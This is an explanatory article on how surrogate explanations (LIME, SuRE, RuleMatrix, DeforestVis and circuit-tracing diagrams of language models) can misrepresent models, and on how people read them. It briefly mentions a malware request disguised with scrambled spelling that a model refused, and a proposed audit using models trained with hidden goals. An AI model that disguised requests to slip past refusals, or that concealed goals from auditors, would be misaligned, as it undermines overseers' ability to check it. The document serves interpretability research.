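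With larger widths, the chart was no longer empty, but the surrogate still didn't fit well. For two wines that the paper examines closely, the surrogate accounted for at most 60% of the variation in the forest's outputs, whatever the width. Increasing the width from 0.75 to 100 changed the order of the features.

The default width is also hard to justify. *s-LIME* gives it as 0.75 and says LIME doesn't explain the number. Laugel and colleagues give it as 0.75 times the square root of the number of features, as does *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025), which considers it too wide to count as local. A rough calculation supports this view. Suppose an applicant is average on 100 independent features, each measured in standard deviations, and LIME's binning is off. The width is then 7.5, and LIME's formula gives about two-thirds of the made-up cases between 13% and 22% of the maximum weight. The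 weighting is meant to favour nearby cases, but virtually none of the made-up cases gets more than 40% because none is close to the applicant.

*Beyond Linear Surrogates* tested several widths on five datasets and three types of model, and found that width significantly affected local fidelity. The average error of its own method, HF-LIME, was 64.8% lower than LIME's, and that of an earlier method, LEMON, was 47% lower. *s-LIME* had already greatly improved fidelity by drawing the made-up cases at distances that match the chosen width, so that narrowing the width produces new nearby cases. With each method at the width that gave its best average score, s-LIME's R² for a neural network on a diabetes dataset was 0.97, compared with 0.72 for LIME. On Compas, a dataset used to study predictions of reoffending, s-LIME's R² was 0.79, compared with 0.31 for LIME.

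Random forests gained little or nothing, with an R² of 0.30 under both methods on Compas. A forest's output changes in steps, so it is flat almost everywhere, and a very local surrogate correctly has slopes of zero. An applicant can't use those slopes to find out how far away the next step is.

No single width suits every case either. *s-LIME* found that the best widths for three cases put to the same neural network were 0.0001, 0.003 and 0.02, a 200-fold range. *BayLIME* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2020) stated that there was no effective way to find the best setting and that people could only try several and see whether the explanations made sense. *Green LIME* (2025) still found the width for each case by running LIME repeatedly, which it describes as inefficient.

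In *s-LIME*'s tests on models whose important features were known, the surrogate identified those features best at the width with the highest R². This supports letting software choose the width by R². But a wide interval can also score well, as in the example of the curve x³ − x, so software that searches for the best score should show the user which width it chose.

The number of made-up cases is easier to set, because more is nearly always better. *ExpProof* (2025) raised the number from 300 to 5,000 for explanations of neural networks, and fidelity rose throughout. But running time grew in proportion to the number of altered images when Zhao and colleagues used LIME to explain why an image classifier recognised a Bernese mountain dog. A 20-second limit allowed only about 100 images, and three runs with that number gave noticeably different explanations of the same prediction.

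This problem particularly affects interactive tools, which have a reason to use small samples because they must respond quickly. An officer might move a slider and think it changed the bars, when they would have changed anyway because the software drew a new sample. A designer can prevent this by reusing the same random numbers, but the bars will then look more certain than they are.

### How SuRE turns a model into rules

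Global surrogates also have settings, and SuRE (Surrogate Rules Explorer) lets users change them. Yuan, Barr and colleagues (2022) describe the tool in *Visual Exploration of Machine Learning Model Behavior with Hierarchical Surrogate Rule Sets*. It approximates a classifier with if-then rules and displays them as a tree. Yuan and colleagues measure coverage and fidelity for each rule, and they calculate a rule's fidelity using only the cases that meet all its conditions.

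The user can set a minimum fidelity, a minimum coverage, a maximum number of conditions per rule, and the number of bins into which SuRE divides each feature. With the default of three bins, a rule about income refers to low, medium or high income rather than an exact amount.

SuRE first trains a random forest, with 100 trees by default, to reproduce the model's predictions. Each node in a tree gives a rule, made up of the conditions on the path from the top of the tree to that node. SuRE works down each path, checking the rules against the user's minimum fidelity, minimum coverage and maximum length. When a rule meets all three, SuRE keeps it and skips the nodes below.

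Rules further down a path are longer, cover fewer cases, and usually have higher fidelity. The first rule to qualify is therefore the shortest and broadest acceptable rule on its path, but often not the most faithful. Yuan and colleagues chose the first qualifying rule because they wanted a small number of rules that people could read.

Suppose the minimum fidelity is 80% and a path begins with "income is low". This condition covers 300 past applicants, of whom the model refused 246, so the rule "refuse if income is low" has a fidelity of 82% and the search stops there. Adding the next condition, "debt is high", would narrow the group to 120 applicants, of whom the model refused 119. It refused 127 (71%) of the other 180. The officer sees only the short rule and doesn't find out that the model refuses low-income applicants much more often when their debt is high.

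If the officer raises the minimum to 85%, the search skips the short rule and keeps the longer one. The displayed fidelity rises to 99%, but the display omits the other 180 applicants unless another rule covers them.

A low minimum can also let in rules about features the model ignores. If the model approves 85% of applicants and ignores age, the rule "approve if age is medium" will match about 85% of its decisions, provided age is unrelated to the features the model uses. The rule passes a minimum of 80%, and an officer could easily take it as evidence that age matters. Comparing each rule's fidelity with the model's overall approval rate would expose the problem.

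The search usually produces far more rules than anyone could read, and many of them overlap. SuRE therefore picks the rule that covers the most cases, then repeatedly adds the rule that covers the most cases still uncovered. It stops when no remaining rule would add at least 0.5% of the cases covered by the full set of rules. Finally, it joins rules that begin with the same conditions into a single tree.

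### What SuRE's settings do

Yuan and colleagues ran the procedure on ten public datasets with between 874 and 12,545 training cases. They tried every combination of the values below, for a total of 400 runs per dataset. They then averaged the results for each value of each setting.

| Setting | Values tried | Main effect of raising it |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum fidelity | 70% to 90% | Large falls in the share of cases covered by the rule set as it approaches 90% |
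| Minimum coverage | 10 to 50 cases | Little effect on most datasets; fewer rules where the model chooses between many classes |
| Maximum conditions per rule | 2 to 5 | Little effect for yes-or-no models; more rules where there are many classes |
| Number of bins | 2 to 5 | Little effect on simpler datasets; more rules and better coverage on complex ones |

Minimum fidelity mattered most. As it rose, the rules for yes-or-no models became longer and narrower, so SuRE needed more of them. For models with many classes, fewer rules met the minimum, so the set shrank. Coverage fell sharply towards 90% on all ten datasets. An officer who asks for more faithful rules therefore gets rules that cover fewer applicants, and won't notice unless the interface shows the rule set's coverage beside the fidelity setting.

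For yes-or-no models, two conditions per rule were enough to cover nearly all the cases. In a separate comparison at a minimum fidelity of 85%, SuRE covered most datasets fully with rules of about two conditions, whereas a single surrogate tree needed much longer rules to reach the same coverage. SuRE used more rules than the tree, though usually no more than about 15. Generating the rules took under 20 seconds on average, even on the slowest datasets.

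Yuan and colleagues score each rule separately because each one describes only part of the data. Their experiments didn't measure how often a finished rule set agreed with the model overall. Two rules can cover the same applicant and give different answers, so the set has no single prediction to compare with the model's until someone decides which rule takes precedence. The minimum fidelity applies to each rule, not to the whole set, so a user who set it to 90% would be wrong to say that the display was 90% faithful.

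### How people used SuRE

Yuan and colleagues also tested whether people could read SuRE's tree diagram. They recruited 24 students with some experience of machine learning, taught them how the diagram worked, and gave them ten scored questions about rules for a loan model. For example, the students had to say which rule a numbered node represented and find the node that covered the fewest applications. At least 22 students answered each question correctly, and more than 90% agreed that the tasks were easy.

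The students could read all the answers off the diagram. One question asked for the model's most probable prediction for applications that matched a rule, but the node showed that too. The results show that people can learn an unfamiliar diagram quickly, but not how well they could predict the model's decision on an applicant whose case the rules described badly.

In a second, more realistic study, seven practitioners from a banking company spent 90 to 120 minutes using SuRE to explore a model that predicted whether loan applicants would default. They thought aloud and had to produce a report on how the model behaved. Yuan and colleagues collected 63 questions the practitioners tried to answer and sorted 53 of them into categories.

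One participant, a software engineer, began by lowering the minimum fidelity to get a small, simple set of rules that gave a general idea of the model. This is a sensible way to start, but a low minimum is also the setting most likely to hide exceptions. The study recorded what people asked and how they used the tool, but it didn't check their conclusions against the model, so it doesn't show whether the simpler rules misled anyone.

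Several participants wanted to change the thresholds in the rules and see whether the prediction changed. Six of the categorised questions were of this kind, and SuRE could not answer them. Yuan and colleagues hadn't expected people to want to build their own rules so often. These questions combine two different requests. Changing the threshold in a displayed rule produces a new rule, whose fidelity the software would have to measure again, while editing an applicant's income gives the model's own prediction.

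The participants almost never reasoned about more than two conditions at once, even though the screen showed longer rules. If this is typical, raising the minimum fidelity may not help much, because it tends to produce longer rules and people may ignore the extra conditions. An officer who reads "refuse if income is low, debt is high and the job is recent" as "refuse if income is low and debt is high" is using a rule with a different fidelity from the one on the screen. Seven people are too few to show that this behavior is typical, but it would be easy to test.

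Participants who knew about lending mostly used SuRE to check their own hunches, while the others followed whatever stood out in the display. A large node stands out because it covers many cases, but coverage is weak evidence of how faithful its rule is.

### A 95% score on a filtered screen

The surrogate in the earlier example agrees with the bank's model on 950 of 1,000 past applications but does much worse on the self-employed. Suppose the top of the screen gives its fidelity as 95%, and the officer filters the display to the 50 self-employed applicants who are young. This group contains 30 of the 50 disagreements, so the surrogate agrees with the model on only 20 of these 50 applications, a fidelity of 40%. Its fidelity on the other 950 is nearly 98%.

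The headline figure is still 95%, which is correct for the full set. But for a yes-or-no decision, an officer looking at this group would do better to assume the opposite of the surrogate's prediction, which would match the model 60% of the time.

The overall score does put a limit on how bad things can get. If the overall fidelity is F and the filter keeps a share s of the cases, the fidelity in view is at least 1 − (1 − F)/s, or zero if that is negative. With an overall fidelity of 95%, the limits are:

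| Share of cases the filter keeps | Lowest possible fidelity in view |
|---|---|
| 100% | 95% |
| 50% | 90% |
| 20% | 75% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 5% | 0% |

When a filter keeps half of the cases, the surrogate's fidelity on them can't be much lower than its overall fidelity, but when it keeps only 5%, the overall score is no useful guarantee. People use filters precisely to look at small groups.

The simplest remedy is to recalculate fidelity for the cases in view whenever the filter changes. This takes almost no extra computation because the software already has both sets of predictions. The new figure will be less certain because it is based on fewer cases. If the 50 applicants are a random sample of similar people, a 95% confidence interval for the fidelity runs from about 28% to 54%. The display should therefore also show the number of cases. Recalculating fidelity doesn't address the problem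 that people who try many filters will find some patterns by chance.

The invented numbers are more extreme than published averages, but uneven fidelity is common. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022) measured how closely global surrogates (small decision trees and generalised additive models) matched their black-box models in different subgroups. The gap between a subgroup's fidelity and the average ranged from zero to 13.5%. The subgroup with the lowest fidelity wasn't always the smallest, and gaps remained even when the black-box model was trained on equal numbers from each subgroup. For local surrogates, using fewer features made the gaps larger. A slider that simplifies an explanation may therefore reduce its fidelity more for some groups than for others.

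The few cases on which a surrogate fails may also be the ones that made the black-box model worth using. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) studied neural networks that predict numbers and found surrogates that matched the networks closely but missed their gains in accuracy over simpler models. In several cases, a high-fidelity surrogate predicted outcomes less accurately than a linear model trained directly on the data. If a bank bought a complex model because it handles unusual applicants better, a surrogate could score 95% on fidelity and still miss that improvement.

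### Showing fidelity on the screen

Some tools show fidelity in more detail than a single overall score. *RuleMatrix* (Ming, Qu and Bertini, 2018) describes a tool that approximates a model with an ordered list of rules, where each case belongs to the first rule it satisfies. A badge beside each rule shows its fidelity, from 0 to 100, on the cases that the rule handles. The badge is green above 80%, yellow from 50% to 80% and red below 50%.

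This would help the officer with the filtered screen if one of the rules handled mostly young, self-employed applicants. If a broad rule handled them along with hundreds of others, the badge would average over them all and could still be green. The cut-offs are also lenient. A green rule can be wrong about the model's decision in nearly one case in five, and when the model approves 85% of applicants, a rule that approves everyone would get a green badge.

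RuleMatrix also lets users filter the rules and the data. When a user hides rules that apply to few cases, the tool groups them into a collapsed row that the user can expand. In a breast cancer example, the filter collapsed seven of the 12 rules.

In another example, Ming and colleagues explained a neural network that predicts diabetes, and its accuracy fell quickly as they filtered towards difficult cases. The network correctly classified 79% of the patients in its training data. After they filtered out patients under 32 and those with very high or low blood glucose, its accuracy on the remaining 74 was 62%. After two more filters, it was 56% on 62 patients. These figures measure the network's accuracy against real diagnoses, not the surrogate's fidelity to the network, but RuleMatrix shows the two separately for each rule. Users need both because a rule can match the model's predictions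 perfectly in cases the model usually gets wrong.

*DeforestVis* (Chatzimparmpas, Martins and colleagues, 2023) shows how a surrogate's fidelity changes with its complexity. The surrogate is a weighted vote among decision stumps, which are decision trees with only one split. The tool trains 50 surrogates with increasing numbers of stumps and plots the fidelity of each, so users can decide how much complexity they will accept for a better match. On a breast cancer dataset, three stumps reproduced over 97% of the model's predictions and 11 reproduced all of them. On a diabetes dataset, eight stumps reproduced over 90%, and the best surrogate needed many more to reach about 96%.

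The plot shows users how much fidelity they would lose by simplifying the surrogate before they do it, which SuRE's minimum fidelity setting doesn't. But the plotted scores cover the whole training set, so, like the 95% headline, they may not hold for a small group. A vote among one-feature stumps is additive, so it also misses interactions between features. The model in these examples, an Explainable Boosting Machine, is itself largely additive, which probably made it unusually easy to imitate.

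DeforestVis also allows the threshold changes that SuRE's users had asked for. In one example, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues raised a stump's threshold from 0.15 to 0.25 because more of the patients between those values had benign tumours than malignant ones. This changes only the surrogate, moving it towards the true diagnoses and possibly away from the original model's predictions. That is reasonable if the surrogate will replace the model, which is one of the tool's purposes, but someone trying to understand the existing model could end up studying their own edits.

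Neither paper tested whether users heed these displays without being prompted. Ming and colleagues asked nine people which of several highlighted rules most reliably represented the original model, and the participants answered correctly 17 times out of 18. This shows that people can read the badge when a question directs them to it. An officer busy with an applicant's case has no such prompt and may accept a rule with a red badge because the rule sounds plausible.

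Chatzimparmpas and colleagues interviewed five experts for about an hour and a half each, without setting them a particular task. The experts liked the plot of fidelity against complexity, and one said it showed how much complexity to add before a simple rule became much more complex. Another noticed that the table of test cases compared the surrogate's predictions with the true outcomes, and suggested adding the original model's predictions so users could see where the two models disagreed.

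## Circuit diagrams of language models as surrogate explanations

The surrogates described so far imitate a model by matching its outputs. Circuit tracing, a method that the AI company Anthropic published in 2025, imitates a language model's internal computation and produces a diagram of the steps between a prompt and the next word. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski et al., 2025) gives a well-known example. Google's small Gemma-2 model completes "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and the diagram has a box labelled "Texas" between Dallas and Austin. The model appears to identify the state first and then its capital.

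Anyone can generate a diagram like this on Neuronpedia, a public website, and click on its parts and rearrange them. The diagram shows the steps of a partial copy of the model, built from more readable parts, although Neuronpedia invites visitors to "trace the internal reasoning steps of a model". As *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out, the diagram explains the copy, and it explains the original only if the copy is faithful. It is therefore a surrogate explanation, even though the language model's workings are open to inspection and merely too complex to read.

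### Replacing part of the model

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them in a series of layers. Each layer has an attention mechanism, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information at each token. MLPs are hard to interpret because a single neuron often responds to many unrelated things.

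*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) replaces a model's MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder, a large set of components that each read information at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and every later one. Researchers call these components features, but they are internal to the network, unlike input features such as income. Training minimises the squared difference between the transcoder's outputs and the MLPs' outputs, plus a penalty that keeps most components inactive. LIME likewise minimises an error plus a penalty for complexity. But the largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, had 30 million components, and people can hope to read it only because about 235 are active per token on average.

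Ameisen and colleagues measured fidelity by running the copy on its own and checking whether its most likely next token matched the original's. For an 18-layer research model, the best copy matched in 50% of cases. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% for a different model and transcoder. Some of the gap may come from the choice of test, because Ameisen and colleagues left out tokens that the original model got wrong or predicted with more than 80% confidence, whereas the later paper used prompts from the tasks it studied.

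People who use the public tools choose from pre-trained transcoders, and their choice affects the diagram they see. On a prompt about countries and their capitals, the average path from prompt to answer had 2.3 steps with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders, which replace each MLP separately. The number of steps a user counts in a diagram therefore depends partly on the surrogate.

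### Making the copy exact on one prompt

A copy that disagrees with the original half the time is a poor basis for a diagram, so the software corrects it. It runs the original model on the prompt, records the difference between each MLP's output and the transcoder's version, and adds these differences to the copy as fixed error terms. It also reuses the original's attention patterns and some of its scaling factors. The corrected copy matches the original exactly on that prompt.

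The correction guarantees this match, so the match doesn't measure the quality of the transcoder. A transcoder that output nothing would also match after the correction, because the error terms would supply everything. Ameisen and colleagues compare the corrected copy to an approximation that agrees with a curve at one point and diverges from it further away.

The viewer displays the error terms as nodes with no inputs, so a user who traces a path back to one can't go any further. In one case, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a request for malware that was disguised with scrambled capitals and misspellings. Almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, and the diagram couldn't show where the refusal came from. The prompt was out-of-distribution for the transcoder, which is a problem for anyone using these diagrams to investigate unusual behaviour.

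Copying the attention patterns causes a gap that is harder to notice, because no node marks it. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, and it correctly chose B, 1945. The diagram traced the answer to components that respond to the text after "(B)". It did not show how the model picked B over the other options, because that happened in the attention patterns. A user could conclude that the model simply copied a letter.

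Neuronpedia now offers diagrams for one model, Qwen3-1.7B, in which approximations replace attention as well as the MLPs. These diagrams can show some of what the older ones omit, but they depend on a second set of approximations.

### Scoring the links

The diagram has a node for each active component at each token, as well as nodes for the prompt tokens, the error terms and the likely outputs. The link from node s to node t has the weight

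A(s→t) = aₛ × w(s→t)

where aₛ is how active s is, and w(s→t) is how strongly the corrected copy passes that activity on to t. The links into a component add up to its total input, much as SHAP bars add up to the difference between a prediction and the average.

Those weights cover direct effects. To find a node's total influence on the output, the software takes the absolute value of every link's weight and scales the weights of the links into each node so that they add up to 1. It then multiplies the weights along each path from the node to the output and adds up the results. Because of the absolute values, a link that suppresses the answer counts as much as one that promotes it.

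Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of this influence the readable parts account for. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces back to the prompt tokens rather than ending at an error node. The completeness score also gives partial credit for nodes that are only partly explained. It is the average share of a node's direct input that comes from components or tokens rather than errors, weighted toward nodes with more influence.

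Suppose that a chain runs from the prompt through two components to the output, and that each component and the output get 80% of their input from the previous step and 20% from an error node. The completeness score is then 80%, but the replacement score is only 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. For a real prompt that ends in "telephone", a cross-layer transcoder scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement. Per-layer transcoders scored nearly the same for completeness, 0.78, but only 0.37 for replacement, which would make sense if their paths are longer and so have more places where error can enter.

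Both scores measure influence inside the corrected copy, so a transcoder that reproduced every MLP output on the prompt would score perfectly even if it computed those outputs by a method the original model doesn't use.

### Pruning the diagram

Even a short prompt can produce millions of links. The software therefore ranks the nodes by influence and keeps the top ones until they account for a set share of the total influence, 80% by default. It then prunes the links in a similar way, with a default of 98%. Ameisen and colleagues say they chose these thresholds by hand and that the choice is arbitrary. The defaults keep about one in ten nodes and one in 500 links.

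The table shows what happened to one diagram for a prompt in which the model completes the acronym for the "International Advanced Security Group". The completeness score here counts everything pruned as an error.

| Share of influence kept | Nodes left | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

The user can change the level of pruning in the viewer. This filter doesn't change the surrogate, but it involves the same compromise as SuRE's settings between making the display readable and accounting for more of the model. Researchers choose quite different levels. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) kept 80% of the node influence, while Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, kept 70% in one experiment and 40% in others.

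Pruning can remove the step that a user is looking for. Patel and colleagues generated diagrams for 100 questions like the Dallas one, at the 40% setting, and looked for the intermediate state or country. One of the pruned diagrams had no component for it. This is reassuring, although these are simple questions with a well-known intermediate step.

The diagrams also omit inactive components by default, whatever the threshold. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" components that promote declining to answer, and components for familiar names suppress them. If the model answers a question because the "can't answer" components are suppressed, the diagram won't show them unless the user already suspects their role and adds them.

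### Grouping and labelling what remains

A pruned diagram still often has hundreds of nodes, so the user picks out the important ones, groups similar nodes and names the groups. The user chooses these names mostly by reading text snippets on which each component is active. Hanna and colleagues pinned 26 nodes for their Dallas diagram and put six of them in a group called "Texas". The viewer stores these choices in the diagram's web address, so anyone who opens a shared link sees the author's interpretation first.

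Groups are useful because individual components are often too specific. Ameisen and colleagues wrote 12 prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no component that was active on all of them. A box labelled "say during" would therefore stand for different components on different prompts. A group can also include components that don't fit its label well. In one diagram, the "Michael Jordan" group included a component that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Michael Jordan.

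Nobody knows how much of the model's behaviour the published diagrams account for. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to score them because they leave out necessary but uninteresting components, such as those that recognise a maths problem. The completeness scores above are for the pruned graph, not for these simpler diagrams. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, gives some idea of how large the difference might be: in related work, the circuits that researchers actually interpreted had a faithfulness score of 0.21. That score measures how much of the model's performance remains when everything outside the circuit is replaced with its average value.

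Grouping and labelling one diagram can take a researcher one to two hours, and several teams have tried to automate it. *ADAG* (2026) groups components by what activates them and how they affect the output. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) groups them by how they respond to a set of related prompts. Patel and colleagues gave a language model a description of each component and asked it to group them.

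The researchers compared the automated groups with those in 15 diagrams that people had annotated. Another language model read a description of a group and had to pick the group's member out of ten components. It succeeded 67% of the time for the human groups and 81% to 83% for automated groups of similar size, compared with 22% for random groups. But a language model wrote the descriptions for both the human and automated groups, so the test compares the groupings, not the labels people had given them. It also doesn't show whether a group plays the role the diagram assigns to it. On arithmetic problems, the automated labels were too coarse to capture structure that researchers already knew about.

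### Checking a diagram on the original model

The diagram describes a copy of the model, so researchers test it against the original. They change the activity of some components, insert the result into the original model, and check whether its output changes as the diagram predicts.

Hanna and colleagues did this with the Dallas diagram. They multiplied the activity of the "Texas" components by −4 and set the "California" components, found with a similar prompt about Oakland, to ten times their original activity. The probability of "Austin" fell from 44% to 9%, and "Sacramento" became the most likely answer at 30%. This is good evidence that the model holds information about the state and that this information affects which capital it names.

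The multipliers are a weakness because they may push the model into a condition that no real prompt would produce, like setting an applicant's age to 21 and their years in the job to 25. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that they often had to use negative multiples because switching components off had too little effect, and they suspect that their interventions capture only part of each mechanism. However, Patel and colleagues got the expected result with gentler changes. Switching off the components for the intermediate state or country made the correct answer less likely, and doubling their activity made it more likely.

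Some checks are almost impossible to fail. Suppose a diagram shows Dallas activating Texas, and Texas activating "say Austin". If researchers suppress the Dallas components while holding attention fixed, the Texas components will nearly always weaken, because the link's weight was calculated from the same connections that carry the intervention. Researchers learn more from whether "say Austin" and the answer also weaken. They also typically try several ranges of layers and report the one with the largest effect, which makes the check easier to pass.

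Addition is a more demanding test because the diagram implies which wrong answer the model should give when some of its components are suppressed. For 36 + 59, Haiku's diagram has one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the components for the 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9. By the same logic, suppressing the 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91. The results supported the diagram's division into separate paths better than its detailed account of the digits.

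Ameisen and colleagues also ran tests that didn't depend on picking a promising example. On 20 prompts, they switched off every component in turn and measured the effect on later components. The sizes of these effects, regardless of whether they were positive or negative, had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence implied by the diagram, where 1 would mean the two orderings matched exactly.

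In another test, they made the same small change in the corrected copy and in the original model. One layer later, the effects in the two models had similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions). The effects differed more in size than in direction. These discrepancies grew over later layers, so a short link in a diagram deserves more trust than a long chain.

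Larger transcoders did slightly worse on this test, even though they matched the original model's next token more often. Someone who chose a transcoder by its fidelity score could therefore get a less faithful account of the mechanism.

### Right answers by the wrong route

*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) shows how a transcoder can match a model's outputs but compute them differently. The model converts each number in a list to its absolute value, treating every number separately. Olah trained a transcoder on random lists and one repeated list, which made up about 5% of the data. The transcoder developed a component that recognised the repeated list as a whole. The model has no such mechanism, but memorising the list let the transcoder use fewer active components. Olah removed the false component by also training the transcoder to respond to small input changes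 as the model does. Olah describes the results as very preliminary, and a fix for a toy problem may not work for a language model.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 conference paper, reports a test on a small model whose true steps were known. The cross-layer transcoder replaced a calculation with several steps with a sum of one-step shortcuts, and its outputs still matched the model's. In the Dallas diagram, the same error would produce links from Dallas to Texas and from Dallas straight to Austin, but no link from Texas to Austin.

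The training penalty helps to explain why. In Ameisen and colleagues' version, the penalty for a component depends on the combined length of the vectors it writes to different layers. Four equal vectors at right angles, one for each of four layers, have a combined length √4 = 2 times that of a single vector. A component that writes to four layers therefore incurs at most twice the penalty of one that writes to a single layer, whereas four separate components would incur four times the penalty. Training therefore favors the shortcut whether or not the original model uses it.

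Intervention checks may miss a skipped step, because researchers usually test the boxes in a diagram and a skipped step has no box. Comparing cross-layer and per-layer transcoders is more likely to help. The same paper offers preliminary evidence that the two sometimes imply sharply different explanations of the same behaviour in real language models. It isn't always clear which explanation is right, but a user who saw both would at least know that the explanation was in doubt.

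*The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), a report on replications by researchers from five organisations, describes a similar disagreement about addition. Other researchers have evidence that language models represent numbers along a spiral and add them with something like trigonometry. Circuit diagrams instead show lookup tables, such as one for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. The tables may give the right output for each sum but miss the structure that connects them.

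Circuits can also be traced without a transcoder. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces them through the model's own MLP neurons, and finds that these circuits need no more active units than circuits built from the components of sparse autoencoders, which are closely related to transcoders. The result is surprising because neurons had done clearly worse than transcoders in the tests by Ameisen and colleagues. A diagram of real neurons can't include a component that the model lacks, but its links still come from an approximate calculation, and somebody still has to prune, group and label it.

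### People reading the diagrams

No controlled study appears to have examined how people read these diagrams. Researchers have tested the transcoders, links and automated labels, but not whether people who study a diagram predict the model's behaviour better than people who see only its answers. The question also concerns non-specialists, since visitors to Neuronpedia had generated more than 7,000 diagrams by the time of the replication report.

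The nearest evidence comes from specialists' own mistakes in labelling components. For addition, researchers can plot how a component responds to every pair of numbers from 0 to 99 and so find out exactly what it does. When Ameisen and colleagues compared these plots with the labels they had given from reading text snippets, they found numerous errors. For example, they had labelled a component "the sum ends in 5" when it actually responds to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. Both descriptions fit many of the same snippets, but the wrong one implies that the component also responds to 32 + 43. Most components can't be checked with such a plot, and newcomers will probably make more mistakes than the people who invented the method.

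A diagram also covers only one prompt. Lindsey and colleagues call it an "execution trace", because it can show how a model added 57 and 39 but not how it adds in general. Someone who sees "Texas" in the Dallas diagram may assume that the model always identifies the state first, just as a loan officer may generalise from the bars shown for one applicant.

Lindsey and colleagues suggest a test of whether the diagrams help. Researchers would train models with hidden knowledge or goals, give people different tools, and measure how long they take to reach a correct hypothesis. Since the researchers would know what they had hidden, they could score the answers without relying on how convincing the diagram looked.

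## What researchers saw when people used these tools

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists answer questions about a model whose training data contained deliberate errors. Data scientists build the kind of model that explanation charts describe, so they should read the charts better than a loan officer would. Six participants used a generalised additive model, whose charts plot the model's own curves, and five used SHAP charts of a more complex model. Both models used 1994 US census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and both were right about 90% of the time.

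Before the sessions, the researchers interviewed six data scientists about problems they often faced at work, then built those problems into the data or the questions.

| Problem | What the researchers did | Participants who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values filled with the average | Entered the age 38 for 10% of the high earners | 4 of 11 |
| Duplicate categories | Gave federal employees three different labels | 1 of 11 |
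| The same information twice | Included education in two forms | 3 of 11 |
| Arbitrary groups | Sorted weekly hours into 0–30, 30–60, 60–90 and over 90 | 3 of 11 |
| Old data | Asked whether a model trained on 1994 data would work today | 10 of 11 |
| Too few cases | Asked how to improve the model using explanations of 20 errors | 8 of 11 |

Participants could answer the last two questions from general knowledge of machine learning, and most did. The other four problems were visible only in the charts or the data, and participants noticed them 11 times out of a possible 44, even though any mention of confusion, suspicion or a need for more testing counted. Yet participants rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7 on average.

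The false ages produced a spike in the chart at 38. One participant wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Another ran a statistical test on the data, found that it agreed with SHAP about age, and gave the highest possible confidence ratings. Both had read the model correctly, because it did give higher scores to people aged 38. Their mistake was accepting the pattern as a fact about income. An unfaithful chart can't explain this mistake among participants with the additive model, because the curve they saw was part of the model.

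Several participants trusted the software because it was public and popular. One said they didn't fully understand SHAP values but assumed the tool showed them for a reason. Two others, however, largely gave up on the charts when they didn't find the explanation they expected.

The study had no comparison group working without charts, so it can't show whether the charts made people better or worse at finding errors. The 11 participants might have missed the same problems in a plain table. They all worked for one company and used the tool in a single session. People may well become more critical of a chart after using it for months.

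### Charts with the wrong labels

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience, using the same data and models. Participants saw charts and the results of commands that people in the first study had run, but couldn't explore anything themselves. About half saw charts with rearranged feature names, so that the least important features appeared most important.

The people with the rearranged charts were just as confident that the explanations were reasonable, but less confident that the model was. They seem to have noticed the strange content but apparently blamed the model for it, not the chart. Even so, they were no less willing to deploy the model and no more likely to voice suspicions about it. Across all the groups, about two-thirds rated the model favourably for deployment.

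Only 5.6% of survey participants accurately described what the score axis meant on the chart for a single prediction, and 1.9% did so for the charts of individual features. About half didn't understand these axes at all, and often mistook the score for the model's prediction or the true answer in the data. The grading was strict, because repeating the axis title counted only as a superficial answer.

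Participants were better at judging how well they could read values off the charts. Their confidence in their understanding correlated at 0.49 with their accuracy on four multiple-choice questions, such as which feature ranked third. A loan officer who feels unsure of a chart is therefore probably right to ask for help, but confidence may reflect only an ability to read the chart. People with more machine-learning experience read the charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model.

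One of the 11 data scientists in the first study wanted a tool that could answer follow-up questions, and the researchers recommended interactive designs. But in a later experiment, Kaur, Conrad and colleagues found that adding interactive elements did not help (*Interpretability Gone Bad*, 2024).

### How practitioners check explanations

In *Position*, a paper that calls for firmer foundations in explainability research, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (July 2026) report a survey of 34 people who had used methods such as SHAP in a recent project. Fifteen said they hadn't known how to check an explanation's quality. Twelve had used a quantitative metric to evaluate correctness, and four had run a user study. Eight hadn't evaluated correctness, and five of them assumed the explanations were correct because they matched expectations.

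That last answer is worrying for interactive tools because their users can adjust the settings until an explanation matches their expectations. Nine of the 34 said it was unclear how to choose a method's parameters. Eighteen people had picked their method because it was easy to implement or well documented, while 10 had done so because rigorous research supported it.

Still, 26 of the 34 said the explanations had helped them moderately or significantly. Moshkovitz and colleagues warn that people who found explanations useful may have been more likely to respond. The survey also provides little evidence about banks or hospitals, because 24 respondents were academics and only six worked in industry. It relied on people's memories of their projects, so it cannot show how many of the unchecked explanations were wrong.

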